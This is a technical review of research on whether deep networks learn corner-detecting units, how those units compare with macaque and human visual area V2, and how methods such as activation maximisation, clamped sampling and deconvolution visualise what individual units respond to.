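Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021), in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, compared two learning rules above a fixed first stage, whereas Lee and colleagues and Hu and colleagues changed the first layer along with the second. The fixed stage consists of hand-designed edge filters at 12 orientations, three scales and 36 positions. It measures the strength of each edge but ignores its phase, the exact position of its light and dark bands. A further step compresses these measurements to 100 numbers, from which the last stage learns 800 units. The training set was 400,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

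One of the rules was ICA, in a version that learns more units than it has inputs. The other was non-negative sparse coding, which describes an input x as a sum of learned patterns Φ with activations a that are never negative. For each input, it chooses the activations that minimise

‖x − Φa‖² + c Σⱼ aⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, so a larger c leaves fewer units active. Sparse coding learned corners, curves, circles and parallel lines. ICA learned mostly units excited by one orientation and inhibited by others around it. It also learned some units on which several orientations converge, which may be related to corners. Both methods used the same images and first stage, so the difference came from the learning rule.

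Increasing sparsity by raising c made the learned shapes larger, because a few units had to account for the whole patch, whereas the strictest sparsity target in the retrained DBN gave plain edges. Therefore, less sparsity in the second layer does not always give corners. It may do so in the DBN because a second layer with the same size and sparsity as the first can copy it.

Bowren and colleagues also showed the six natural patches that most strongly activated each selected unit, which the 2007 study had not done. The corner units' patches contained lines meeting at right angles, sometimes with other shapes nearby. One corner unit also responded to crosses, so even its strongest responses were not specific to corners.

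Bowren and colleagues then tested how much information about angles each model carried. They drew pairs of joined lines at six angles, varying their length, position and rotation, and trained a linear classifier to identify the angle from all 800 activations. The classifier was right 90.8% of the time with ICA, 81.8% with sparse coding at c = 0.5, and 47.8% at c = 4, compared with about 17% for guessing. It was more accurate on the model with fewer obvious corner units. They suggest that at c = 4 the units had become too large to pick up the angle between two short lines. A layer can evidently carry information about angles without units that look like corners, and having such units doesn't guarantee that it carries much.

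Within limits, these results support the view that corners are a regularity of natural images. Sparse RBMs, K-means and sparse coding all learned corner-like shapes, and Bowren and colleagues list another two-layer model that did so after normalising its first-stage responses. But ordinary RBMs, a sparse DBN with a strict second-layer target and ICA learned few clear corners from the same kind of images. The regularity is in the images, but a learner needs a suitable kind of sparsity to represent it in separate units. The case would be stronger with a control that trained the same learners on artificial images with the same mixture of orientations and scales but no joined edges. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Bowren and colleagues report one.

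### What V2 neurons respond to

The 2007 argument also relied on the match with V2, which depends on angles being a good description of what V2 neurons respond to. That was already doubtful in 2004, when Ito and Komatsu found that the neurons they recorded responded about as strongly to a single half-line as to their best angle. *Extraction of Surface-Related Features in a Recurrent Model of V1-V2 Interactions* reviewed the evidence and found little sign of cells specialised for junctions. One earlier study had found cross-selective cells only in V4, the area after V2, and in regions beyond it.

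Later recordings also made selectivity for angles seem less distinctive of V2. *Underlying neuronal mechanisms to integrate stimulus features embedded within contour stimuli* (Ito, 2011) reports that V1 is already selective for bent lines, and that V2 inherits this selectivity and makes it more varied. Part of the selectivity comes from neurons that respond less when their preferred line extends past a certain point at one end. Such a neuron responds more to a line that bends at that point than to one that continues straight, without needing to detect the second arm. *A comparative study of shape representation in macaque visual areas* (2007) compared V2 with V4 and found that their differences did not follow their order in the visual hierarchy.

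Researchers meanwhile began using textures such as bark or gravel to study V1 and V2. They synthesise an image that reproduces the statistics of a natural texture, including how edges at different positions, orientations and scales occur together. They then compare responses to this image with responses to a noise image that has the same overall amount of each orientation and scale but lacks those relationships. V2 responds more strongly to the texture, while V1 shows little difference. Bowren and colleagues cite a human brain-imaging result in which V2 responded about 30% more strongly to the texture (the difference between the two responses, divided by their sum, was about 0.13).

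Sensitivity to texture is compatible with sensitivity to corners. Yu, Schmid and Victor (2015), in *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2*, measured how macaque neurons respond to statistical relationships among the brightnesses of several points. They found that sensitivity to the relationships that are informative about natural images arose mainly in V2. They propose this sensitivity as a common basis for V2's responses to corners, junctions, illusory contours and natural textures. On this account, a neuron can respond to corners because they contain these relationships, without being specialised for corners.

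In *A Two-Layer Model Explains Higher-Order Feature Selectivity of V2 Neurons* (2022), Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues reached a compatible result by fitting a model to individual neurons. They showed two macaques images made of small overlapping striped patches with six orientations and three scales. The model takes a weighted sum of V1-like responses, with only a few non-zero weights, and passes it through a nonlinear function, much as a second-layer unit in a DBN does. Although they fitted the model only to responses to the striped patches, it also predicted how neurons responded to textures. A sparse combination of edges, the structure that Lee and colleagues proposed, can therefore account for texture responses as well, though the combination is not usually a corner.

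Responses to natural images suggest that V2 neurons often combine edges that excite them with nearby suppressive edges at right angles. Rowekamp and Sharpee (2017) reported this arrangement in *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2*, and found that it repeats across space to form textures or texture boundaries. Such a neuron responds less when a perpendicular line appears close to its preferred edge, which is nearly the opposite of what a right-angle detector would do.

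Rowekamp and Sharpee (2025), in *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, extended the analysis to V1, V2 and V4 with a two-layer model. In all three areas, the second layer tended to combine edges along their own direction, which selects for long contours. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024), in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, found consistent anatomical evidence when they traced the V1 neurons that project to small sites in V2. Those neurons preferred a broad range of orientations, but with a strong bias towards the orientation of the V2 site. Both patterns resemble the contour units that Lee and colleagues found alongside their corner units. These are tendencies across many neurons, so some V2 neurons may still combine lines that bend.

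Texture is not a complete description of V2 either. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (November 2025) reports recordings in which the average separation between responses to texture and noise, in units of their spread, was −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. The two sets of responses therefore overlap almost completely at a typical V2 site, and the separation is much larger in V4, the next stage. *Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture* (2025), a human imaging study, also found stripes in V2 that are selective for colour and for binocular depth. A network trained on small grey patches could not reproduce either kind of selectivity.

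### What a match with V2 can establish

The angle statistics are not enough to single out the DBN as a model of V2, because k-means produced similar curves with a different learning rule. Boynton and Hegdé had also reproduced one neuron's crossed stripes without any learning, by adding two V1-like filters. As more methods produce corner detectors, it becomes more likely that natural images tend to lead to them, so a match with V2 is weaker evidence of how the brain learns.

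Matching V2's texture sensitivity has the same weakness. As Bowren and colleagues raised c, their sparse coding model became more sensitive to texture, and at c = 2.5 its average index was 0.112, close to the V2 value. But they could compute the index only for pairs of texture and noise images that produced some response, which at that setting was only 2.4% of pairs.

A stricter test is whether a model can predict each recorded neuron's response to each image. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) use recordings from 103 V2 neurons, and their V1 and V2 tests use 450 texture and noise images. They fit a weighted combination of a model's units to each neuron and check its predictions on images left out of the fit. They point out that models with the same architecture and training images tend to score similarly but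 may capture different aspects of the responses. With hundreds of units to combine, even a network with random weights predicts the responses of V1 neurons fairly well.

Yerxa and colleagues therefore repeated the fit while limiting how many units it could use, from 1,000 down to 5. Trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from random ones when only a few units were available. In V2, models differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units contributed. This limited fit comes closer to the 2007 study's question of whether single units in a network resemble single neurons. The images in this test are textures and noise, however, so a high score gives little information about corners. Separating the DBN from K-means on corners would require measuring how the same neurons and units respond to whole angles and to each arm alone, because only the DBN's second layer has a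 threshold that can keep a unit inactive until both arms are present.

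## Searching for a unit's preferred input by gradient ascent

The evidence for corner units in the 2007 network came from weight pictures and from a family of drawn shapes. Erhan and colleagues wanted a method that uses neither, works for a unit in any layer and returns an image. They wanted it partly to check whether other methods would give the same patterns as the corner pictures that Lee and colleagues had made by combining first-layer filters. They objected to those pictures, among other things, because the number of filters to keep is arbitrary. When they drew some themselves for comparison, they used 100 filters per unit, a number they call subjective.

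### The algorithm

Training changes a network's weights to suit the images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to suit one unit. If h(x) is the unit's response to image x, the search looks for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is a constant. Without this constraint, the search could raise the total input of a first-layer unit forever just by raising the contrast. The search has five steps:

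1. Start from an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of h, which gives, for each pixel, how fast h rises as that pixel's value increases.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to norm ρ, the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until h hardly rises any more.

Erhan and colleagues took h to be the unit's total input, before the logistic function is applied. The same image maximises both the input and the output, but the logistic function is almost flat when the output is near 0, so a search using the output would have hardly any gradient to follow there. They let pixels take values outside the range of the data because restricting them to between 0 and 1 gave worse results on handwritten digits.

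The search accounts for the nonlinearity below the unit but not for the unit's own bias. The bias adds the same constant to the total input for every image, so it can't affect which image maximises that input. The two constructed units described earlier have identical weights but biases of −2 and −6. The search would return the same corner for both, although one of them is nearly as active for a single line as for the corner.

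Gradient ascent can produce a corner even for a unit with no threshold. Suppose the unit's response is a + b, where a and b are the contrasts of two edges that don't overlap, and the constraint is a² + b² = 1. One edge alone gives a response of 1. Two equal edges have a contrast of about 0.71 each and give 1.41, so the search produces an image with both. We can conclude from a corner in the final image that both edges contribute to the response, but not that the unit responds specifically to their combination.

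### Why the result can match a weight picture

Suppose a second-layer unit has weight vₖ from first-layer unit k, whose filter is wₖ and whose activation is sₖ. The slope of the logistic function at activation s is s(1 − s), so the gradient of the second-layer unit's total input is

Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ

The gradient differs from the weighted-sum picture, Σₖ vₖwₖ, only in the factor sₖ(1 − sₖ) on each term. When the first-layer units all have activations near 0.5, this factor is close to 0.25 for each unit, and the gradient is about a quarter of the weighted sum. If that remained true throughout the search, every step would add the same pattern, and the rescaled image would converge to the weighted-sum picture. For this to happen, the factors only need to be equal across units.

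When the factors are unequal, the search favours edges with larger factors, even if their weights are the same. For example, a corner unit might have a weight of 3 from each of two edge units, with the horizontal edge already in the current image. If the horizontal edge unit has an activation of 0.98 and the vertical one 0.5, their factors are about 0.02 and 0.25. The next step then adds the missing vertical edge with a weight of 0.75 and the horizontal edge with a weight of only 0.06. A difference between the final image and the full weighted sum therefore shows how much the first layer's nonlinearity matters for that unit.

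Erhan and colleagues compared the methods on the second layer of a DBN trained on handwritten digits. Many of the pictures shared some features, but the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of the patterns the search found, and the search gave sharper results. They judged this by eye and noted that they had no objective measure. They did not apply the search to a sparse DBN like Lee and colleagues' 2007 model, so the comparison tests how Lee and colleagues drew their units but not the units themselves.

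### Sampling with one unit held on

A DBN can also generate images, which gives another way to picture a unit. Erhan and colleagues clamped one hidden unit, holding it at 1, while the other units in its layer and the units in the layer below repeatedly updated each other at random. Every 100 rounds, they passed the current state down to the pixels to get one sample image. They then looked at the samples or averaged them.

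Bayes' rule connects this to the search:

P(x | h = 1) = P(x) · P(h = 1 | x) / P(h = 1)

Activation maximisation looks for the image with the highest P(h = 1 | x), however improbable that image is. Sampling also depends on P(x), the image's probability under the network. The two methods agree if nearly all the samples are the same image, but otherwise they can differ a great deal.

Sampling can distinguish the two constructed units, even though the search returns the same image for both. Suppose patches with one of the two lines are ten times as common as patches with both, and ignore patches with neither. The unit with bias −2 has an activation of 0.88 for one line and 0.998 for both, so about 90% of its samples would contain only one line. The unit with bias −6 has activations of 0.12 and 0.88, so the share would be a little under 60%. A unit with a strong preference for corners may therefore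 still be on mostly for single lines, because single lines are so common.

Erhan and colleagues show samples from a few units trained on natural patches, and each of these units produced roughly one pattern. Units trained on digits produced one or two patterns each, and the average of a unit's samples sometimes looked like two digits laid over each other. The samples resembled training images, whereas gradient ascent gave something more like parts of images. But sampling requires a generative model, so they could not use it on the other kind of network they studied, which had the corner units.

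### Gratings in one network, corners in another

Erhan and colleagues trained two networks, each with three hidden layers, on 100,000 whitened 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. One was an ordinary DBN with no sparsity penalty, and the other was a stacked denoising autoencoder. A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct an image from a copy in which random noise has replaced some of the pixels. Researchers stack denoising autoencoders greedily, as they do RBMs.

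In the DBN's second layer, the search found a mix of gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, and patterns like short edges. In the autoencoder's second and third layers, it found more complicated patterns, including corners. The paper shows 144 units from each layer but does not count the corners.

The DBN result agrees with the 2007 study's control network of ordinary RBMs, so two groups using different tests found that ordinary DBNs learn few corner units from photographs, if any. The DBN, K-means and sparse coding experiments suggest that a learner needs a suitable kind of sparsity to form corner units. The autoencoder result complicates this explanation because the autoencoder had no sparsity penalty. Training on noisy images may have made its activations sparse, but Erhan and colleagues do not report whether it did.

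The two networks differed in their first layers as well as their learning rules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. The autoencoder's first layer had learned short oriented edges and the DBN's had not, so the DBN's second layer had no such edges to join. Erhan and colleagues had chosen each network's settings by how well it reconstructed images, and the RBMs with edge-like filters never had the lowest reconstruction error. They also observed that changing the learning rate for contrastive divergence produced qualitatively different features. The gratings could therefore be partly due to how they selected the network. Selection can't fully explain why ordinary DBNs lack corner units, though, because Lee and colleagues did get edges in the first layer of their control and still found hardly any corner units above it.

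### Repeated starts, other units and larger patches

Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random images for each unit and kept the result with the highest response. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar peak values. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image and could have many peaks. They concluded that either they were "consistently lucky" or the units tended to have a single dominant peak.

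The agreement between the nine runs is weaker evidence for a single peak than it seems, because all nine started from the same kind of random noise and so covered very little of the space of possible images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the same agreement in later networks, including for units that turned out to have several quite different preferred inputs.

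Erhan and colleagues also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and recorded all the activations in a grid. The strongest values lay on the diagonal, which holds each unit's response to its own pattern, so the patterns were mostly specific to one unit. This is the closest the study comes to testing selectivity. But they first normalised the grid to remove the effect of units that respond to very many patterns, which are the unselective units such a test should expose. The grid also contained no partial patterns, such as one arm of a corner.

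On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged to a single optimum. The samples from a clamped unit split into many different patterns, and their average was no longer interpretable. Erhan and colleagues suggested that digits and 12-by-12 patches are simple enough for the methods to work and that larger patches are too varied. They expected convolutional networks to help.

### Adding assumptions about natural images

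Later researchers applied the search to large convolutional networks that classify photographs, and at first it mostly returned noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image of fine speckle that a network classifies as a bell pepper. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) attribute such patterns partly to the operations that convolutional networks use to shrink their feature maps. The networks of 2009 had no such operations, which may be one reason fixing the norm was enough for them.

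The usual remedy is to subtract an image prior, a term R(x) that is large for unnatural images, so that the search maximises h(x) − R(x). The prior can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, or the search can blur or slightly shift the image at every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such methods because earlier versions gave less recognisable images. Olah and colleagues point out that penalties on fine detail also discourage genuine edges, which is a drawback when looking for corner units.

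A stronger prior uses a generator, a network trained to turn a short code into a realistic image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels. This gives much more natural pictures, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether a feature comes from the generator or from the network under study. Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to real images from a dataset, with the 2009 method near the unconstrained end.

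Finding several preferred inputs for one unit requires a different method. Nguyen and colleagues cite a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, and describe starting the search from averages of different groups of real images. Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and penalise similarity between them. For one unit in the classifier InceptionV1, the plain search produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied images included some without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. The dataset images that most activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, penalising similarity can itself introduce unrelated details.

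*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, an early follow-up to the 2009 work, shows a unit's preferred input along with its invariant directions, the changes to that input that affect the response least. For a corner unit, this could show that one arm of the corner can turn or fade without changing the response much. The 2007 study's tolerance counts measured something similar, but only for drawn lines.

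The search can also uncover behaviour that nobody thought to test. Nguyen and colleagues describe using it on a network that writes captions, to find images that produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches but no birds, which suggested that a branch alone could lead the network to mention a bird. They tested this by editing the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

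### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

For a decade, researchers mostly judged these pictures by how convincing they looked. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well the pictures help people predict activations. Participants saw reference images, some that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and some that activated it very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.

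Experts did no better than lay people, and units picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones. The task was deliberately easy because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range, so a good score is weak evidence that people could predict moderate activations, such as a corner unit's response to a single edge.

The scores also overstate how much people learned from the preferred images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of task on two other networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. Participants still scored above chance, with 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the options. That shortcut can't explain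 the whole advantage of photographs over synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, people scored 73% with photographs and about 65% with synthetic images.

Supporters of the search reasonably reply that it should isolate what causes a response. In a photograph of a dog, a unit might respond to the eye or to the whole face, and real images rarely separate the two. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit, made two copies with a plain square covering different places, and asked crowdsourced participants which copy activates the unit more. Participants chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66–67% with several kinds of reference that used photographs,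 and 60% with no references.

A strategy of always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible scored 63%. Synthetic pictures therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs. The covering squares were large and all the same size, so the test could have missed an advantage for small features. Participants tended to score higher when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit.

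Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a picture. In their main study, Colin and colleagues examined six vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a weighted combination of units. Participants saw a synthetic picture of each direction, nine photographs that strongly activated it and maps of where it was active. They then either described the direction or clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to be active. People were most confident in their descriptions for the network DINOv2, but it had the lowest clicking score of the six. It scored 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, while the best network scored 86. This is a reason for caution about the older corner pictures too, since Lee,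 Hu, Erhan and their colleagues all sorted such pictures by eye.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its units produce arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on natural images stays almost the same. Few people would have a motive to do this, but it proves that a unit's picture need not reflect its ordinary behaviour.

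They then checked an unmodified InceptionV1. For each class of object, they ran the search on the class's output unit and compared how the resulting image and real photographs of that class activated every layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic image's similarity to photographs of its class stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore activate a unit strongly while producing different activations in earlier layers than photographs do. The check covered only output units, whose correct class is known, and hidden units may behave differently.

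Better pictures can't fully solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images that give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, can't guarantee a better prediction for a new image than always guessing halfway between the two values. It can't even guarantee a correct answer about which value the new response is closer to. These results describe worst cases, however. People in the prediction experiments did better than chance, so the pictures of trained networks do contain useful information.

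The proof by Geirhos and colleagues covers even linear functions of several pixels, but in that case it relies on each pixel being able to vary separately between 0 and 1. If the image's norm is fixed instead, as in the 2009 work, the image that most activates a first-layer unit is proportional to its filter. That image and the unit's highest and lowest total inputs describe the unit completely, because the two values determine the filter's scale and the bias. This guarantee does not extend to the second layer, where researchers reported corners, because of the nonlinearity below it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to explore, not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with dataset examples and other methods.

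### Recent alternatives to the maximum

Some recent methods do not search for the highest activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that established methods fill their images with repeated fragments when applied to modern networks. Their method adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. This discourages repeated fragments, which would cause too many high activations. The method also gives more weight to the activations that matter for the chosen unit, which keeps out backgrounds such as grass behind an animal. Participants in a user study found the pictures easier to understand. For a hidden unit, though, the references are the image patches that activate it most, so the result can't reveal a preferred feature that is absent from those patches.

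Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a unit should be described by a whole distribution of images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and s(x) is the activation it produces, they draw images from

q(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0 these are ordinary natural images, and as β grows, strongly activating images become more common. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Zhou and colleagues contrast it with keeping only images above a cutoff, where many of the chosen images barely pass and a slightly different cutoff can change the selection.

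This is similar to the clamped sampling of 2009, which also weighted images by how probable they are and how likely they are to turn the unit on. The main practical difference is that Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the samples realistic, so they can study networks that do not generate images, such as the vision model DINOv3. As with the earlier generator methods, the samples depend on how well the generator represents natural images. If a supposed corner unit is nearly as active for one edge as for two, this kind of sampling would produce many images with only one edge, whereas activation maximisation would still return a corner.

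## From edges to object parts in convolutional networks

According to a common account of image networks, the first layer detects edges, the next joins edges into corners, and later layers assemble these into parts of objects and then whole objects. The corner units of the 2007 study fit the second step. That study could not test the later steps, because a patch of 14 by 14 pixels is too small to show most objects. Two researchers from that study also worked on *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009), which adapted the DBN to photographs of around 200 by 200 pixels.

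### Shared filters and pooling

In a convolutional DBN, the hidden units come in groups. The units in a group share one filter and one bias, and each applies them at a different position in the image. A group's activations therefore form a map of where the filter matches, later known as a feature map. A "corner unit" in such a network is a whole group, and training updates its filter using every position at once.

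The network also shrinks each map before passing it on. It divides the map into small blocks, usually 2 by 2, and connects each block to one pooling unit. At most one unit in a block can be on, and the pooling unit is on exactly when one of them is. If Iⱼ is the total input to unit j, then

P(unit j is on) = e^(Iⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ e^(Iₖ))

P(pooling unit is on) = 1 − 1 / (1 + Σₖ e^(Iₖ))

where the sums run over the block and the 1 in the denominator stands for the state with every unit off. Lee and colleagues call this probabilistic max-pooling. Ordinary max-pooling passes on the largest activation in each block, but it works in only one direction, whereas a DBN must also be able to generate images from the top down.

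Suppose a corner gives one unit in a block a total input of 2 and the other three −2 each. That unit's activation is 0.84 and the pooling unit's is 0.89. If the corner moves by one pixel and stays inside the block, the first unit's activation falls to 0.02, but the pooling unit's stays at 0.89. If the corner crosses into the next block, a different pooling unit comes on. Pooling therefore builds in some tolerance to small shifts, which the 2007 network would have had to learn.

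### Corners from scenes, parts from faces

Lee and colleagues first trained two layers on photographs of natural scenes, with 24 filters in the first layer and 100 in the second. The first-layer filters became oriented edge detectors. They wrote that many of the second-layer groups "responded selectively to contours, corners, angles, and surface boundaries". They show weighted-sum drawings of the filters but report no corner count or angle test. The result extends the 2007 finding to a new architecture, but with weaker evidence than the original.

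The sparsity penalty again mattered, since the first layer failed to learn edges without it. In a 2011 version of the paper, Lee and colleagues give sparsity targets of 0.003 for the first layer and 0.005 for the second. These targets complicate the idea, from the experiments with K-means and retrained DBNs, that corners need a second layer less sparse than the first. A pooling unit is on whenever any of the four units in its block is on, so its average activation is about 0.012. The second layer is therefore less sparse than the first layer's units but sparser than the pooling units that feed it. It can't meet its target by copying single pooling units, so it may have to combine them.

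Lee and colleagues kept a first layer trained on natural scenes and trained two new layers above it on up to 100 pictures from a single category of Caltech-101, a collection of labelled object photographs. The categories included faces, cars, elephants and chairs. The second-layer drawings now looked like parts of the object, and the third-layer drawings like larger arrangements of those parts. On handwritten digits, a first layer again learned pen strokes, and a second learned bigger pieces of digits.

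The second layer thus learned corners from scenes, face parts from faces and digit parts from digits. None of these networks learned edges, corners, parts and objects in four successive layers. That familiar sequence combines the second layer of one network with the second and third layers of another. A second layer learns corners when trained on scenes, but not every network has to go through a corner stage.

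Units trained on natural scenes were useful for recognising objects. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the first-layer activations for Caltech-101 pictures, using 30 training images per category, and it was right 60.5% of the time. Adding the second layer's activations raised this to 65.4%. The gain could come from the corner detectors, the contour detectors or any other units in the second layer.

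### How specific the part units are

To measure how selective units were for object categories, Lee and colleagues trained one network on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars, then tested how well individual units separated the category their network had learned from the other two. The 2007 study had not measured how selective its units were.

For a given threshold on a unit's activation, precision is the share of images above the threshold that show a face, and recall is the share of faces that are above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually adds false alarms. The measure is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 1 if every face ranks above every other image. If the three categories were equally common, a unit that responded to all of them alike would score about 0.33.

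| Average area under the curve | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The rise with depth is large and appears in all three categories. But a face unit was tested only on ranking faces above motorbikes and cars, so a unit that responds to any smooth oval could score well. A unit's precision also depends on how common faces are. Suppose a unit responds above some threshold to 90% of faces and 5% of other images. If a third of the images are faces, 90% of the images above the threshold show a face, but this falls to about 15% if one image in a hundred is a face.

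Position may also have helped. Lee and colleagues divided each unit's map into regions, took a high quantile of the activations in each, and chose the number of regions and the quantile that were most informative about the category. If the objects in a collection sit in similar places, a unit can score higher because of where a pattern appears as well as what the pattern is.

They also trained a network on a mixture of cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes. For each unit, they measured the uncertainty about an image's category given that the unit was strongly active (above 0.95). With four equally common categories, this uncertainty is 2 bits if the activity gives no information about the category and 0 if only one category ever causes it. The uncertainty fell from layer to layer. This measure directly shows what a strong activation implies, though again only among four kinds of picture.

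In a generative network, a unit for part of a face can be active where no face is visible, because a face is likely to continue there. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues blacked out the left half of face pictures. In a single upward pass, the second layer hardly responded to the black half. When they let the layers update each other repeatedly, the third layer's response to the visible half activated second-layer part units on the black side.

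### Measuring tolerance to change

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues scored how well a unit keeps responding as its preferred input changes. They gave every unit its own threshold, set so that it "fires", meaning its activation exceeds the threshold, for about 1% of random inputs. The score is

S = L / G

where G is the share of random inputs on which the unit fires, and L is the share on which it fires among altered versions of the inputs that activate it most. In their main test the inputs were patches of natural video, and the altered versions were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later.

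Suppose three patches strongly activate a corner unit, and the unit fires on 6, 3 and 2 of the 11 frames around each patch. Then L is 11/33, or 0.33, and with G at 0.01 the score is 33. A unit that fired on every nearby frame would score 100, and one whose firing was unrelated to its preferred patch would score about 1.

The convolutional DBN improved on every test between its first and second layers.

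| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Striped grating, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Striped grating, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video with sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video with rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The relative gain was greatest for rotation in depth, tolerance of which nobody had built into the network. The tolerance was still low in absolute terms, since a score of 19.3 means units fired on only about a fifth of the frames within a twelfth of a second of a preferred patch. Part of the gain may come from the size of the units. A second-layer pooling unit covered 31 by 31 pixels and a first-layer one only 11 by 11, so the same movement displaced a smaller share of what the second-layer unit covered.

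Depth helped stacked autoencoders, which lack shared filters and pooling, much less. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained the best network at each of three depths 100 times and found a small but statistically clear improvement. Deeper layers lost a little tolerance to movement and gained more tolerance to rotation. Changing the sparsity and the penalty on large weights in a single layer had a bigger effect and raised its score from 25.9 to 32.4. Stacking layers is therefore not enough to produce units that keep responding to a feature as it moves.

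The two constructed units with biases of −2 and −6 get the same score, although only one of them needs both lines. Both activations rise with the same weighted sum, so the same 1% of inputs lie above each unit's threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve can't distinguish the units either, because it also depends only on how a unit ranks images.

Goodfellow and colleagues also looked for units that carried information about the categories of Caltech-101. They had trained their networks on outdoor scenes without artificial objects, and none gave good results. They suspected that the algorithms of the time could not learn units highly selective for such categories from natural images alone. This fits the earlier experiments, in which units for object parts appeared after someone had selected pictures of the right objects.

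Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, also noted that the 2009 face units were trained on aligned pictures from a single category, and tried to do without such selection. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Its best unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, the best unit in the untrained network scored 67.0%, the best first-layer unit 71.0%, and the best of 100,000 training patches used as plain filters 74.0%. When Le and colleagues removed images with detected faces from the training data and retrained the network, the best unit scored only 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original unit depended on training on faces. The best units for human bodies and cat faces reached about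 77% and 75%, against about 68% for plain filters. These units learned something real, but "face detector" overstates the accuracy of the face unit, which misclassified nearly 6,800 of 37,000 test pictures even though Le and colleagues chose the unit and its threshold on those same pictures.

### Projecting an activation back to the image

By 2013 the leading image networks learned from labels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a convolutional network to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Its hidden units output max(x, 0), so an activation is no longer a probability and has no upper limit. They objected that activation maximisation needs careful initialisation and doesn't show which variations of a pattern a unit tolerates. They wanted to show which parts of real photographs caused a strong activation. Their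 method, the deconvolutional network, works backwards from one activation:

1. Run a photograph through the network. At each pooling step, record the position of the largest activation in each block. These records are called switches.
2. Pick one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
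5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters flipped horizontally and vertically, which spreads each value over the inputs below in proportion to their weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the result is an image.

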